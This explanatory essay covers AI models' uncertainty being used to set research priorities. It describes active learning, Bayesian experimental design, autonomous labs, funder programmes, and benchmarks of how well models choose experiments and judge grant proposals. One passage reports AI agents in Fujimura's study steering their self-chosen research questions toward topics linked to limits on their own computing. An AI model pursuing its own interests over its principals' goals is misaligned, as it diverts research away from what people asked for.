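# When AI systems' knowledge gaps set the agenda for scientific research

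## What it would mean for a model's gaps to set research priorities

A research agenda is the set of questions, experiments and observations that receive money, people and equipment. Governments, charities, companies and scientists set agendas, mostly through committees, calls for proposals and peer review. AI systems can now contribute, because a model that makes predictions can usually also estimate how uncertain each one is, and a list of the most uncertain predictions resembles a list of things to find out. Machine-learning researchers have long used this idea on a small scale in active learning, where a model chooses the data for its own next round of training. It is still an open question what happens when the same procedure decides which science a society pays for.

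A model's knowledge gap is something the model predicts badly or with low confidence, whether or not people need to know it. A model of disease may have low confidence about something any district nurse could explain, or high confidence about something nobody has studied. Salem, White and colleagues (2025), in *GAPMAP*, used language models to find a different kind of gap, the human ignorance that biomedical papers either admit outright or only imply. For example, if a compound improves a biological marker in mice, but that marker tracks patients' health poorly, then nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. They suggest that lists of such gaps could support funding decisions. This is a fairly conservative use of AI, since the lists record what people don't know, while a ranking by the model's own uncertainty need not.

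### A health agency and its list

Suppose a health agency has money for four studies next year. It has a model that predicts how patients respond to treatments, and its staff ask which studies would improve those predictions most. What follows is a loop:

1. The model predicts outcomes for many combinations of patient, illness and treatment.
2. It reports how unsure it is about each prediction.
3. Software turns those reports into a ranked list of studies, perhaps with an allowance for cost.
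4. The agency pays for the top four.
5. The results go into the training data of the next model, which produces next year's list.

Laboratories already run a smaller version of this loop. In the "self-driving laboratory" that King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, software selects an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result updates the model that selects the next one. The agency's loop differs at step 4, because the studies on the list compete with everything else that public money could buy. The sums can be large. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion commitment. As part of it, NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, is helping to assemble data that predictive models of biology lack. NIH expects the models could later help choose which ideas to test.

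The loop can fail at several points. Steps 1 and 2 can fail because a model's uncertainty covers only questions it can represent. If the patient records have no entry for damp housing, the model may predict asthma badly, but its list will never include a study of damp.

Step 3 turns a measure of uncertainty into a target. Once funding depends on that measure, anything that raises it attracts money, and a noisy instrument or a badly trained model will raise it just as well as a real scientific unknown.

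The results at step 5 answer the agency's questions, but they are also training data, so the ranking at step 3 can drift, without anyone intending it, away from patients' health and towards whatever most improves the model or its maker's product. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let AI agents choose their own research questions. In one development run, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, which relate to the kinds of limit that the instructions had placed on the agent's own computing.

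### What "unsure" means

A model of this kind assigns each explanation a probability, called the prior before a result comes in and the posterior afterwards. For example, it might have two explanations of how a drug affects people over 80, one in which 60% of them recover, as in younger patients, and one in which only 30% do. With no evidence yet, each gets a prior of one half. If one patient over 80 then takes the drug and recovers, the posterior for the 60% explanation rises to two thirds, because recovery is twice as likely under that explanation. On this view, an experiment is useful if the expected shift in the model's probabilities is large, and exact formulas exist for calculating that shift.

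Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, call the shift that a result actually brings "Bayesian surprise". They also describe programs that are rewarded for taking actions whose consequences they predict badly, and that learn to play many computer games this way without relying on the score. These programs carry out steps 2 and 3 of the loop on a small scale, and they are decent evidence that seeking out what one doesn't know can work. It is less clear whether this leads to what scientists care about. Krenn and Champion had over a hundred research group leaders rate how interesting they found more than 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, but cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

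A model's hypothesis space is the set of all explanations it can consider. In the drug example, it holds just two. King argues that the language in which a scientist, human or machine, states hypotheses determines what that scientist can discover. Now suppose that the drug works as well in the old, with 60% recovering, except that half of them also take a common blood-pressure pill that cuts recovery to 20%. Neither explanation is right. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Overall, 40% of the patients recover, so a trial of 200 will see about 80 recoveries, and the model will then assign odds of roughly 120,000 to one to the 30% explanation, even though it is false. Doctors could use the fact that the pill interferes with the drug, but neither explanation includes it, so the model cannot represent uncertainty about it and it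 never reaches the list.

The model in this example still cannot predict which patients will recover, but it treats that as chance. Researchers distinguish reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, which more data would remove, from irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of data removes. A system for choosing experiments should target only the reducible kind. Here, though, the model classifies some reducible uncertainty as irreducible. Recording use of the blood-pressure pill would make a good part of the apparent randomness predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can often explain what another model treats as noise, although there are real exceptions such as radioactive decay, which physical law makes random. Specialists also disagree about how to classify the error that comes from using the wrong kind of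 model. As *Position* (2025) explains, some count it as irreducible because no data will remove it within that kind of model, and others as reducible because a better kind of model would. The classification matters to funders because a model that labels some variation as irreducible will assign no value to a study of it.

Even "more data" is ambiguous, because it matters where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which all the training data come from one region, where every outcome is a fair coin toss. The question concerns another region, where a single hidden fact settles the outcome. The model's uncertainty about that outcome is reducible, since one observation from the second region would remove it completely, but a million more tosses from the first would not reduce it at all.

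That fits the health agency fairly well. If the hospitals it already draws on never give a drug to infants, more records from them will not show how the drug acts in infants. A model that could detect this gap would identify the study worth funding, which is probably the best technical argument for letting a model's gaps guide spending. The difficulty is detecting the gap. A common way to estimate reducible uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but Young proves that under some training conditions this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

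### Carrying out a goal and choosing one

*Automating Pursuitworthiness*, a March 2026 preprint by the philosopher Khosrowi, distinguishes two easily confused roles that AI systems have played in research so far. Some systems carry out a research goal that people have set. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People decided that protein structure was the problem, what would count as an answer and why it mattered, and the system searched for the answer. Such systems tend to succeed where the problem has clear boundaries, good data exist, and there are far too many possibilities for people to search. Other systems help to choose the goal by forecasting discoveries or suggesting questions and hypotheses to pursue, which Khosrowi calls agenda-setting.

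Khosrowi mainly criticizes AI systems that learn from published papers and expert ratings. The preprint's objection is that the makers of these systems move from predicting what scientists will do to recommending it, even though money, fashion and personal networks help determine what scientists do, and research that is likely to happen may not be worth doing. Ranking questions by a model's uncertainty doesn't copy fashion in this way, but it uses uncertainty as a proxy for value, which is no better justified because a prediction can be very uncertain and matter to no one.

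Khosrowi judges such a system by comparing the research that would happen with it and without it. The system might speed up work that researchers would do anyway, lead them to good work they would have missed, or help them avoid some dead ends. It might also draw them into work not worth doing, or keep them from good work they would otherwise have done. Lost work of this kind is hard to detect because nobody can inspect studies that never took place, and it is even harder to detect if the system's recommendations change the trends they forecast.

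In practice there are many stopping places between the two roles. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates four responsibilities: choosing the objective, choosing the next experiment, handling the physical work, and deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory can hand over any of these and keep the others. King has a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, has a similar one that mentions money. In the middle of that scale the AI adapts experimental plans but refers budget changes to people; at the top it identifies the questions and allocates the resources. Put together, the two scales give roughly this ladder:

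| What the AI system decides | What people still decide | Nearest level in King |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment to suggest | Whether to run it, and the programme around it | 2 |
| The sequence of experiments on one question | The question, the available actions and their limits | 3 |
| Subsidiary questions within a broad field | Overall goals, resources, ethical limits, review points | 4 |
| Which problems matter and how to divide the budget | The outer limits on operation | 5 |

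King's judgement is that present systems mostly work in fields that people have chosen, and rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

The health agency's list doesn't fit neatly on this ladder. Staff approve every item, which resembles the first row, but the items are whole studies competing for a budget, which belongs in the last. A committee that funds the top four entries each year still approves the studies but has given up most of its control over the agenda.

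The wording of a model's instructions can also influence what it chooses to study. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that told the agents where to look. When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agents mostly chose to study computer systems and AI tools. When Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the 15 candidate questions were about societal problems, and the agent went on to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water. Fujimura points out that these were not controlled comparisons, because other parts of the instructions changed too. Still, whoever words the agency's request to its model sets a good deal of the research agenda, perhaps without noticing.

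### The case for handing some of it over

No one can read all the scientific literature any more, so connections between separate fields can go unnoticed. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson combined separate bodies of work on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome to form a hypothesis that no one had published. A machine that reads everything should find more such connections than a committee can.

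Experiments are also expensive. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of bad ones without wasting much. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and settles only part of the question. A poorly chosen experiment wastes more time and money there, so a good method of choosing is more valuable. Scientists can still make the final choice. In Zitnik's version of the loop, they decide which experiments to pursue while AI keeps checking hypotheses against the incoming results.

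The argument with most force, I would say from the evidence, is about people.

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, found a mismatch between the treatment research that patients and clinicians want and the research that scientists do. The University of Cambridge's *How can we … use LLMs to understand whether disease research happens* (2025) describes a project that used a language model to identify the diseases studied in about 300,000 papers from elite medical journals, so that research could be compared with need. It warns of underinvestment in the regions where the burden of disease is greatest. The project used AI to expose a human blind spot, but the standard it used was the burden of disease, which comes from outside the model, rather than the model's own uncertainty.

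People have better methods for setting research priorities than the average committee. *Ethics and health research priority setting* describes how the James Lind Alliance, a British body, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about treatment. They typically start with 60 to 70 questions, cut these to 20 or 30 through a survey that gives patients and carers the same weight as clinicians, and agree on a top ten at a workshop. The Alliance deliberately keeps drug companies and other businesses out of the process, whereas an agency that took its list from a commercial AI model would be letting a business influence its priorities.

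Automated research still reflects the priorities of whoever pays for it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that Genesis, the US Department of Energy's large AI-for-science programme, follows the agenda of the institutions that built it and deliberately neglects climate, and that questions outside such programmes become slower to pursue and harder to fund. Khosrowi makes the related argument that automation can spread one set of flaws across many users at once, in answer to the complaint that human agendas are just as flawed.

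Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask why a system that knew human values perfectly should not choose the research questions. They concede that scientists and funders already choose most of them with little input from the people affected. Their answer is that knowing what people value would not give the system the authority to choose for them. Even if a machine could forecast an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The analogy is more convincing for a choice between studying dementia and studying malaria than for the choice of the next laboratory test. Heidari and Mohseni accept that machines can make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards, can reject proposals and give reasons for what they adopt.

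Khosrowi doubts that the natural compromise, in which people set the goals and the model picks the studies that serve them, would divide the work cleanly. Researchers often discover what they value as they work. Many of the ethical worries about bias and fairness in machine learning, for example, arose only as that research advanced, and then changed its direction. People under pressure to publish or win funding also have strong reason to accept the model's list of studies as given.

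## Where models already influence experiments and funding, and how well they choose

Several automated laboratories already use the compromise that Khosrowi doubts, in which people set the goal and a model picks the experiments. Governments and charities, which divide money between whole fields, still make nearly all their choices themselves. But supplying data that AI systems lack has become a reason to fund some projects, and at least one foundation uses language models to help reject proposals.

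### In the laboratory

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that its "AI scientist" had made new discoveries about brewer's yeast. The system builds on earlier robot scientists made by Ross King, the study's senior author. The first, Adam, also worked on yeast. It stored rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. His second robot, Eve, searched for drugs, and the Chalmers team has now added language models and automated reasoning to it.

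The researchers gave the updated system data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of previous studies (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The system then identified questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the outcomes. So people fixed the organism, the background knowledge and the equipment, and the system chose questions within those limits. King told Chalmers that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities. The findings are narrow. For example, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), published in a Royal Society journal, reports that glutamate slows the growth of yeast cells treated with a compound called spermine.

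GPT-5 had less freedom in the project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, because the companies had already set the goal of making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process makes proteins with machinery taken out of cells, so it needs no living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the companies connected the model to an automated laboratory. The test protein was a fluorescent one that is a standard benchmark in the field, as R&D World reports. Over six months, the system ran 36,000 experiments and reduced the cost to $422 per gram.

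The protein's cost was 40% below the previous best, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Shetty and colleagues at the two companies write that the system designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the data and generated new hypotheses. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, gives the human scientists some of the credit. The system had a single number to lower, so it didn't have to judge whether cheaper protein was worth pursuing.

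Running experiments faster can also create problems. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction and decide what to test next. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its scientists published a paper saying the lab had made dozens of new materials within days, but they later had to correct it after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. When each result helps select the next experiment, a misread result can also send later experiments in the wrong direction.

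The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, is funding projects to test how much of the scientific process AI systems can carry out. Its call for proposals, *AI Scientist*, asked for systems that could do everything from forming a hypothesis to writing the final report. *AI in Science* reports that the call drew 245 applications, the most for any ARIA call up to then. The agency doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects, each lasting nine months.

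The applicants chose the problems, which include Alzheimer's treatments and the ageing of batteries. ARIA asked each team to name a "base" problem it was confident its system could solve and a harder "extension" problem. Every final report must state clearly what any human did. Those statements could become some of the best evidence on whether people or AI systems make the choices in automated research, since outsiders otherwise depend on press releases. ARIA expects that, as AI makes hypotheses abundant, the bottleneck will shift to testing them in the real world. If so, choosing which hypotheses to test will matter more.

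### In data programmes and national plans

Among public programmes so far, OpenBind comes closest to funding research because of gaps in a model's knowledge. It is a British-led consortium that measures how small molecules, called ligands, bind to proteins. Most medicines work by such binding, and AI models predict it poorly, in large part because they have few measurements to learn from. The consortium plans to produce more than 500,000 protein-ligand structures in five years, with up to £8 million of government money. That is twenty times the total collected in the previous 50 years, according to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* (2025). Frank von Delft, one of the consortium's leaders, said that experimental scientists had until now generated data as a by-product of answering their own questions, and that they would now "produce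 the data their AIs actually need".

The first release is much smaller, at about 0.14% of the planned total. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* reports X-ray images of 699 compounds bound to one protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them. The protein comes from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. Oxford says that current models struggle with proteins unlike those in their training data, so the choice of the next proteins probably matters more for closing that gap than the number of compounds tested on each.

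Neither Oxford nor Diamond says in its announcement who picks those proteins. Models' general weakness justified the programme, but there is no sign that anyone chose EV-A71, which is of obvious medical interest, because a model was uncertain about it. That could change, since Fergus Imrie, an OpenBind researcher at Oxford, expects better models to help guide future experiments.

The British government wants more programmes of this kind. Its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) calls OpenBind a powerful model for future consortia and says the government will put generating new data ahead of tidying up old data. The government also plans to fund automated laboratories whose data will be "sensitive to the needs of model developers". Elsewhere, the strategy tells funders to ask what data the country needs to solve the challenges it faces, which is a better approach because it starts with the challenges.

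The strategy's five priority fields include medical research and fusion energy. Ministers chose them for existing British strength, fit with wider government strategy and opportunities for AI-driven progress. Under the last criterion, a field can gain money because AI works well in it, so AI systems influence the agenda without recommending anything.

In the Genesis Mission, by contrast, officials chose the problems and AI is the tool for solving them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) gives two reasons for the selection: measurable benefit to Americans, and the potential for faster progress using the programme's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. Nuclear clean-up is a typical example. The department's full list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, first describes an estimated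 $540 billion liability and about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste, then proposes an AI model trained on more than 30 years of operating data from the department's plants.

IFP, an American think tank, finds that the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges come largely from existing projects at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, rather than from a new survey of all of science. This fits the earlier criticism that Genesis follows the agenda of the institutions that built it. The department had awarded $320 million for the shared AI platform and was offering another $294 million to teams working on the challenges. IFP wants fewer challenges with clearer goals, but warns that any cut would cause friction, because some laboratories would lose out and members of Congress would defend the ones in their own states. Officials might like a model's ranking because it would not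 represent any state, but members of Congress could still overrule it.

### In grant review

Among these funders, the la Caixa Foundation in Spain gives language models the most direct part in deciding which proposals go forward. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how the foundation uses them for triage. The models first pick out applications that look unlikely to succeed. People then give those applications a fast-track review to guard against mistakes, and the foundation can reject the ones that fail it without using more of its experts' time.

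The models can therefore help remove a proposal but cannot award a grant. Their influence is mostly modest, though a reviewer who knows that software has marked an application as weak may read it less generously.

None of these funders has handed a whole budget to a model, though some other small or private funder could have done so unnoticed. At la Caixa, people check the models' rejections, and in the government programmes people decide where the money goes. Thelwall and colleagues suggest a few exceptional cases in which a funder might accept an AI decision on its own. These include emergency funding, grants too small to justify the cost of expert review, and choices among proposals that pass a quality threshold, which some funders already make by lottery.

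### Tests of choosing the next experiment

Whether AI systems should influence experiments and funding depends partly on how well they choose. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the real records of biology laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an agent received the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to commit to a next step. Each answer was marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. Five agents tried each task once.

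GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, and the other three agents passed between 18% and 30%. The agents did best at recognising what something was, such as what a measurement meant, passing 47% of those criteria. They passed only 21% of the criteria that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

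In one task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them strongly activated a signalling pathway called NF-κB early on. The records contained no test of whether this activation caused the cell deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues reran the task with GPT-6 Astra, adding a sentence that told it to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a correlate, and its score rose from 20% to 75%. When they gave the model one-sentence hints on five core decisions that no agent had got right, it got all five right.

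They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That seems half right. The hints added no biology, but whoever wrote them knew the answer, and seeing which consideration matters is a large part of choosing an experiment.

The 41% is hard to interpret. Reilly and colleagues report no score for human biologists, and they treat the laboratory's decision as correct, though another good laboratory might have decided differently. They also reworked any task that an AI solver passed trivially, which pushes scores down. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce such tasks for partners, so it has some interest in showing that models need them. The gap between interpreting and choosing is more informative than the overall score, because these problems affect the scores for both.

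*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. It tests models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard. Scores measure efficiency, so a model that matches the expert's result with half the computing gets a 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3, at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the human standard of 1.

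On LabBench, the same model passed only 9% of the criteria on experiment design, the best result of the five agents. The gap is probably due to feedback. In TasteVal a bad experiment uses up some computing time, but its result helps the model choose the next one, whereas in LabBench the model commits once and sees no results. These models may also be better suited to AI research than to cell biology. Because TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, it is good evidence for letting a model run a series of cheap experiments towards a measurable goal. It is weaker evidence for letting a model choose a health agency's trials, which take years, cost millions and have purposes that people disagree about.

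Sherburn also found that the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final performance on the problems did not accelerate in the same way. Recent models seem to need far fewer experiments to reach good results, but the results are improving more slowly than the efficiency.

The strongest models are also more reliable when their tools are inaccurate. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which an agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material. It gets a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and may design four more experiments. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample, and nobody tells the agent. In those cases, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2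 were reliable at their default settings.

### Tests of judging research proposals

Choosing between whole projects is closer to what a funder does, and models do worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

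Baig and colleagues found that, before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise the figure, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that people held with strong confidence after discussion. The test therefore keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. On these fairly clear cases, other researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time.

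The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. A funder would worry more that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An applicant who echoed the wording of a funding call would presumably benefit.

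One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection has some force, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal.

General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on these pairs.

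In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals, across four research areas, with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on the concrete approaches. The comparison tests forecasting, so a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good. Still, the results suggest that a model can name a promising area more easily than a promising study, which is what a funder needs to choose.

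The largest test on real grant proposals comes from Thelwall and colleagues, who used 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. To protect confidentiality, they worked on a secure system with no internet access, which limited them to six small or medium-sized models. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. It scored each application ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. Like the other models, it gave higher scores than people did, and over a narrower range, so only the ranking was useful.

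The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Reviewers are outside experts who assess individual proposals, and panellists are committee members who compare the shortlisted ones.

| | One person with another | Gemma with one person | Gemma with the average of several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Panellists | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

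The human baseline is low here too. Gemma agreed with an individual reviewer only a little less than another reviewer did. Its 0.26 is not comparable with the reviewers' 0.24, because an average of several opinions is steadier than any one of them. It did much worse against the panellists, but they read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement probably comes from having read the same reviews, which Gemma was not given. Gemma was also given only two sections of each application, and much stronger models now exist, so these figures may understate what current AI could do.

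Thelwall and colleagues also calculate that a funder who used Gemma's scores to choose between two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average between 57% and 61% of the time. They found comparable numbers in their survey of similar work. In a 2026 study of 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994, Sandström and Thelwall found a correlation of 0.24 when Gemma read the full text and 0.33 when it read only the title and summary. For proposals to use a physics facility, correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

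Suppose a funder using triage like la Caixa's receives 1,000 applications and a model flags the 100 it ranks lowest. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average and both follow a bell curve, then by a rough calculation about nine of those 100 will be among the 200 that the reviewers would have rated highest. Rejecting 100 at random would lose 20 of them. The model is therefore clearly better than random rejection, but the fast human check would still need to catch about nine good proposals.

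Those nine may not be a random sample of good work. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts might be more open than a model to proposals on an emerging problem, such as a new virus. If so, the proposals most in need of rescue will often be on unfamiliar subjects, where a quick check is least likely to reveal their value.

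## How a model scores an experiment before it is run

The models in those tests judged experiments and proposals by reading about them, much as a human reviewer would. An older approach, Bayesian experimental design, calculates in advance how much researchers are likely to learn from each experiment. It needs a set of possible explanations, a probability for each, and the chance of each result of each experiment under each explanation. These are enough to calculate the score, though the calculation is sometimes very large.

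### Entropy and information gain

The arithmetic starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question has one bit of entropy if both answers are equally likely, and none if the answer is certain. A question with four equally likely answers has two bits, because two yes-or-no questions can settle it. If one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, learning the likely answer would be barely surprising (0.15 bits) and learning the unlikely one very surprising (3.32 bits). The weighted average of the two is 0.469 bits.

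Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to measure what an experiment teaches. Statisticians now call the measure expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, x)]

Here x is the experiment, θ (theta) is what the experimenter wants to learn about, and y is the result. H(θ) is the uncertainty about θ beforehand, and H(θ | y, x) is the uncertainty that remains after running x and seeing y. Nobody knows y in advance, so E averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability under the model. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the same quantity is the expected shift from prior to posterior, so it forecasts the Bayesian surprise that Krenn and Champion measure once the result is in.

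Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Before the test, the uncertainty is one bit. A positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 90%, and a negative one lowers it to 10%. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

We can calculate the same figure from the result instead of the hypothesis. Positive and negative results are equally likely, so the result has one bit of entropy. Someone who knew whether the hypothesis was true would still be unsure of the result because of the 10% error rate. That uncertainty, 0.469 bits, is noise. Subtracting it from the result's entropy leaves 0.531 bits of information about the hypothesis.

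The table splits three experiments in this way. The last is a single patient in the earlier drug example, where the recovery rate for people over 80 is equally likely to be 60% or 30%.

| Experiment | Entropy of the result | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that errs 10% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Toss of a fair coin, unrelated to the hypothesis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One patient in the drug example | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.067 |

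The coin toss is as unpredictable as the test but gives no information about which explanation is right, so a system that looked only for unpredictable results could not tell them apart and might choose experiments that produce only noise. The patient's outcome gives about an eighth as much information as the test because many patients would recover, or fail to, under either explanation, which is one reason trials need so many people.

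To choose an experiment, software lists the candidates and uses the model to simulate results for each. It then works out how each simulated result would change the probabilities and picks the candidate with the highest average gain.

Experimenters should recalculate the scores after every result. If the test comes back positive, running it again is expected to yield only 0.211 bits, assuming its errors are independent, and a different experiment may now be the better choice. If the second result is negative, the odds return to 50/50 and the uncertainty rises to a full bit. A single result can therefore leave the experimenter less sure than before, even though the average gain is never negative.

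These sums are easy with two explanations and two results, but they take much more computing for realistic models. For every simulated result, the software must estimate how probable that result was across all the explanations, which usually means running a second set of simulations inside the first. With the standard method, halving the typical error takes about eight times the computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Rainforth and colleagues think the amount of computing needed has probably been the largest barrier to scoring experiments this way, and they describe newer techniques that have reduced it considerably.

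The model supplies every probability in the formula, so if the model is wrong, faster computing won't correct the scores. Suppose the evidence justifies even odds on the hypothesis, but an overconfident model gives it a probability of 99%. The test then scores 0.025 bits instead of 0.531, and will probably rank below an experiment on some other question. Overconfidence therefore distorts the choice of experiments as well as the model's predictions, because the model gives low scores to the experiments most likely to reveal its mistake.

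### Better parameters or better predictions

In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) applied this kind of score to a learning system that chooses its own data. The paper sets out three criteria, which differ in what the system is trying to learn about. All three assume that the truth lies in the hypothesis space, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

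An experiment can be scored by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, or about its predictions for cases that somebody cares about. Active learning has mostly targeted the parameters, using a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that BALD can favour data with little relevance to the predictions of interest.

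They give a mathematical example in which a model fits a very flexible curve, and its user needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1. Knowing the curve's height at one point helps a lot in predicting nearby points and almost not at all in predicting distant ones. Suppose the measurements are all far from that range and far from each other. Each one gives the model information about a new stretch of the curve. As their number and spacing grow, the total information gained about the curve grows without limit, while the information gained about the stretch between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

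Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments. They used BALD to choose which points to label, up to a total of 50, from pools of between 100 and 100,000 points. The model's accuracy got worse as the pool grew. A bigger pool contains more unusual points, and BALD gives these high scores because the model is most uncertain about them. With the largest pool, BALD did much worse than choosing at random.

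The expected predictive information gain (EPIG), an alternative to BALD, starts from a target population, the cases on which the user wants good predictions. It scores each possible label by how much that label would reduce the model's uncertainty about a case drawn at random from the population. EPIG performed well on the largest pool. It also matched or beat BALD on telescope readings, satellite images, speech recordings and handwritten digits. Its lead was clearest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, so most of the available labels were of little use.

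A funder that ranked studies by how much they would teach its model would have the same problem as BALD, and might end up paying for the most obscure studies on offer. Ranking them by how much they would improve predictions for a target population is much better, but somebody has to choose that population, and information theory can't determine which choice is right. If the health agency counts every patient equally, studies of common illnesses will tend to score highest, whereas counting every illness equally would favour the rare ones.

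The choice of target cases may not need to be very precise. In the handwriting tests, EPIG still performed well when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew them from the mixed pool. A rough target may therefore be enough to keep a system away from unusual but irrelevant cases, though it would not settle how much weight to give rare illnesses.

### Scoring questions with a language model

The models in these examples come with explicit probabilities. A language model can consider a far wider range of explanations, but nobody has listed them and given each a probability. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found a way to extract a good enough approximation of such a list from the model. They tested it mainly on the game 20 Questions, with a second language model giving the answers.

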